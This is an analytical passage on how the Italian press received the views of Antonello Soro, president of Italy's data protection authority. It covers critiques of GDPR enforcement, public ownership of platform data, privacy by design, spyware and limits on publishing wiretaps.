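The Italian press wrote more about Soro's annual speeches to parliament and his 2019 book than about *Persone in rete*. These articles critically examine ideas he held when he published *Persone in rete*, but they don't judge the book itself.

Vincenzo Vita was the most persistent critic, though a friendly one. A former junior communications minister, he had sat in the Senate for Soro's Democratic Party and wrote for the left-wing daily *il manifesto*. On 7 June 2017, he called Soro's latest annual report "beautiful and impossible", meaning that the speech was effective and mostly right, but that the legal tools behind it, though advanced for their time, would not work in the future.

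Vita pointed out that Stefano Rodotà, the Garante's first president, had warned from the start against relying on rules alone. When Italy passed its first data protection law in 1996, the main question was where to draw the line between public and private. Twenty years later, companies were tracking people everywhere, whether they wanted it or not. Vita thought governments should at least make the big internet companies pay serious taxes and reveal "the magic formula of the algorithms". Vita concluded that the debate about what else to do had barely begun.

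Both of Vita's remedies need legislation, so this is a weaker argument against law than it first appears. Italy did introduce a 3% tax on some digital revenues of large companies in 2020. The demand for the formula looks weaker now, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that a complex formula would not count as an explanation.

Soro accepted part of the criticism. In January 2019 he argued that the law had to rewrite its categories for new technology, because the internet had become the place where people exercise or lose their rights. So he agreed with Vita that old legal concepts were not enough, but was more confident than Vita that lawmakers could replace them.

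Blitz Quotidiano's *Soro, Garante della Privacy*, a comment on the July 2018 speech, raised a second doubt, calling the GDPR "perhaps too complex to be really applied". It also complained that the government had still not issued the decree adapting Italian law to the regulation, which came that August. The Garante's later fines show that an authority could apply the GDPR to companies within its reach. But cross-border cases were slower, and in late 2025 the EU adopted a separate regulation to set deadlines for them, so the article's doubt was partly justified.

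The article was otherwise favourable. It described Soro's speech as thinly veiled praise of politics, because only politicians can reconcile the public's demand for transparency with each person's need for privacy. It also supported a proposal from the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, for unions to negotiate over the algorithms that organise work, from meal deliveries to Amazon. Soro usually discussed individual rights, which may allow a rider to get a single decision changed. Union bargaining would add a way to negotiate the rule behind that decision.

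Soro's case for action that July was partly about security. He said in *Relazione 2017* that data breaches, including those reported since March, had affected more than 330,000 people in all. He expected people to become more vulnerable as each connected object gave attackers another way in, and he wanted governments to make data protection a public policy priority. A bookseller's description of his 2019 book includes a similar warning by Soro, credited to the newspaper *la Repubblica*, that in a war the threat would come from attacks on digital systems and not from tanks.

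Marco Dalla Libera's review of the 2016 book, *A. Soro, Liberi e connessi*, was gentler than Vita. It appeared in a University of Ferrara journal for teachers and mostly summarises the book approvingly. It reports that Soro considered whether people should give up such an unruly technology and decided against it, because a country cannot effectively forbid something that remains possible elsewhere and because the internet has done a great deal for social life and access to information. The review concludes that traditional legal thinking can provide only part of the answer, and that the rest must come from greater awareness and from cooperation among users, schools, public authorities and companies, including companies whose interests conflict with those of users.

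Vita wanted a confrontation with those companies, and later events support that view. Meta changed how it offered personalised advertising in Europe after court rulings and a fine, and little suggests that better-informed users would have achieved the same. These events also weaken Soro's first reason. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so Europe can change what a platform does there even if the platform changes nothing elsewhere.

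### Should the public own the data?

In a June 2020 column on Soro's final annual report, Vita made a more radical proposal, public ownership of the data that Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Twitter "improperly" possessed. Vita praised the authority's work and welcomed Soro's suggestion that the state invest in a public cloud, with strict safeguards, to store data, which Vita saw as a first step towards public ownership. Vita thought the pandemic made this urgent because these companies held knowledge that could help fight the virus, while the government was relying on a rather fragile contact-tracing app, Immuni.

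Vita acknowledged that Soro had not gone so far, but claimed that he had laid the foundations by asking for rules to implement a 2016 European directive. Vita thought Article 20 of the directive contained the beginnings of a shift from a private to a public approach to data. This is hard to find in the text. The directive covers the use of personal data by police and criminal courts. Article 20 requires them to build safeguards into their systems, but does not transfer data from companies to the state.

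A public cloud does not naturally lead to public ownership either. A government can keep its health records on its own servers without acquiring any of Facebook's data. Italy has since set up a national cloud for public bodies, but a company with private shareholders runs it, and some of its services use technology from the American firms that Vita wanted to rein in.

Soro does not seem to have answered Vita directly. His objection to treating data as property would apply to any owner, and given his warnings about state surveillance, he would probably not have welcomed state ownership of everyone's searches and messages. Vita could reply that companies already hold this data, and that voters can at least remove a government.

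### Do built-in safeguards give platforms more power?

Fabozzi reviewed *Democrazia e potere dei dati* in *il manifesto* on 21 November 2019 and found its pages on investigators' spyware convincing. For Fabozzi, the crucial question was how people can defend themselves once a few platforms practically own them. Soro's answer was data protection by design, but Fabozzi thought this left the question open and risked giving the platforms even more power, much as happens when governments ask social networks to separate fake news from truth.

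The review's example was a Facebook project in Australia against revenge porn, the publication of intimate images without consent. People who feared that someone would post such images had to trust Facebook with the pictures they most wanted to keep private, sending them in advance so that its software could recognise and block copies.

The example shows a bad design more than a flaw in the whole idea. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity since December 2021, turns an image into a digital fingerprint on the user's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms. But Meta helped develop the service, and it works only on platforms that choose to take part, so some of Fabozzi's worry remains.

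Immuni, the app that Vita thought fragile, is a better test. It used a system from Apple and Google that kept records of people's contacts on their own phones instead of in a central database. This was data protection by design in almost exactly Soro's sense. But people got this stronger privacy because two companies could overrule elected governments on a question of public health. Apple and Google set conditions for governments and did not let apps on the system collect location data. Britain first tried to build a centralised app without the system, and gave up in June 2020 after the app failed to detect most iPhones.

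Soro was somewhat aware of this danger, since he had warned against delegating public functions to algorithms. He seems to distinguish between a law that sets what a company's design must achieve and a government that leaves the company to decide. The distinction is sound, but it depends on regulators who understand the technology well enough to write the requirements and check the result, and in 2020 Apple and Google understood their phones much better than any ministry did.

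### Wiretaps and the freedom to report

Blitz Quotidiano raised a different objection, about journalism, in response to Soro's speech of 7 May 2019. It considered the Garante the most effective of three independent watchdogs and supported Soro's call for transparent algorithms. Its only reservation was that concern about wiretaps in criminal cases must never limit the right to report the news, and it asked him to clarify his position.

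The archived copy of the article has no named author, but Vita may have written it. Its description of the speech as "efficace e in gran parte condivisibile" (effective and largely right) repeats Vita's words from 2017, and the site had published Vita's columns before. If Vita did write it, much of this praise and criticism came from one sympathetic writer and is weak evidence of opinion in the Italian press as a whole.

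Ruben Razzante, writing in the Catholic online daily *La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana*, took the opposite side on wiretaps, calling the speech balanced and treating the public shaming of suspects as the real threat to liberty. The article is careless in places, claiming for instance that about 200 countries outside Europe were modelling their laws on the GDPR, when there are fewer than 200 in total outside Europe. But it quotes Soro at length, including most of the clarification that Blitz Quotidiano wanted.

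Soro criticized "transcription journalism", which relies on private conversations in court files that have nothing to do with the crime. Such reporting can hurt both suspects and people who are not under suspicion. He mainly wanted to deal with the problem at its source. Since 2013 the Garante had promoted common safeguards against leaks in prosecutors' offices, and he said most offices had eventually adopted them. He also gave qualified support to a reform that tried to keep irrelevant conversations out of the transcripts.

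This approach leaves journalists free to publish what they obtain, but it does not fully answer the objection. A conversation may be irrelevant to a crime and still matter to voters, for example if it shows a minister promising a job to a friend. Under Soro's approach, prosecutors and judges would decide whether to include it in the file based on its relevance as evidence.

The press sided with Soro on spyware. He told parliament that the law had left out many of the safeguards the Garante had suggested, and that spyware hidden in publicly available apps could lead to mass surveillance, even by mistake. Fabozzi described such a case, in which about a thousand people with no link to any investigation downloaded Exodus, a program for police investigations that had ended up in Google's app store. Exodus could switch on the camera and record nearby conversations, and it sent what it collected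 to Amazon servers outside Italy. Fabozzi also found it ironic that an early target under the looser spyware rules was Luca Palamara, a prosecutor and former president of the magistrates' association, which had criticised stricter rules in 2017.

Italy now does more than keep irrelevant material out of the files. A 2024 law forbids journalists to publish a wiretap's content unless a judge has reproduced it in the reasons for a decision or the parties have used it at trial. This is close to the kind of limit on reporting that Blitz Quotidiano had feared.
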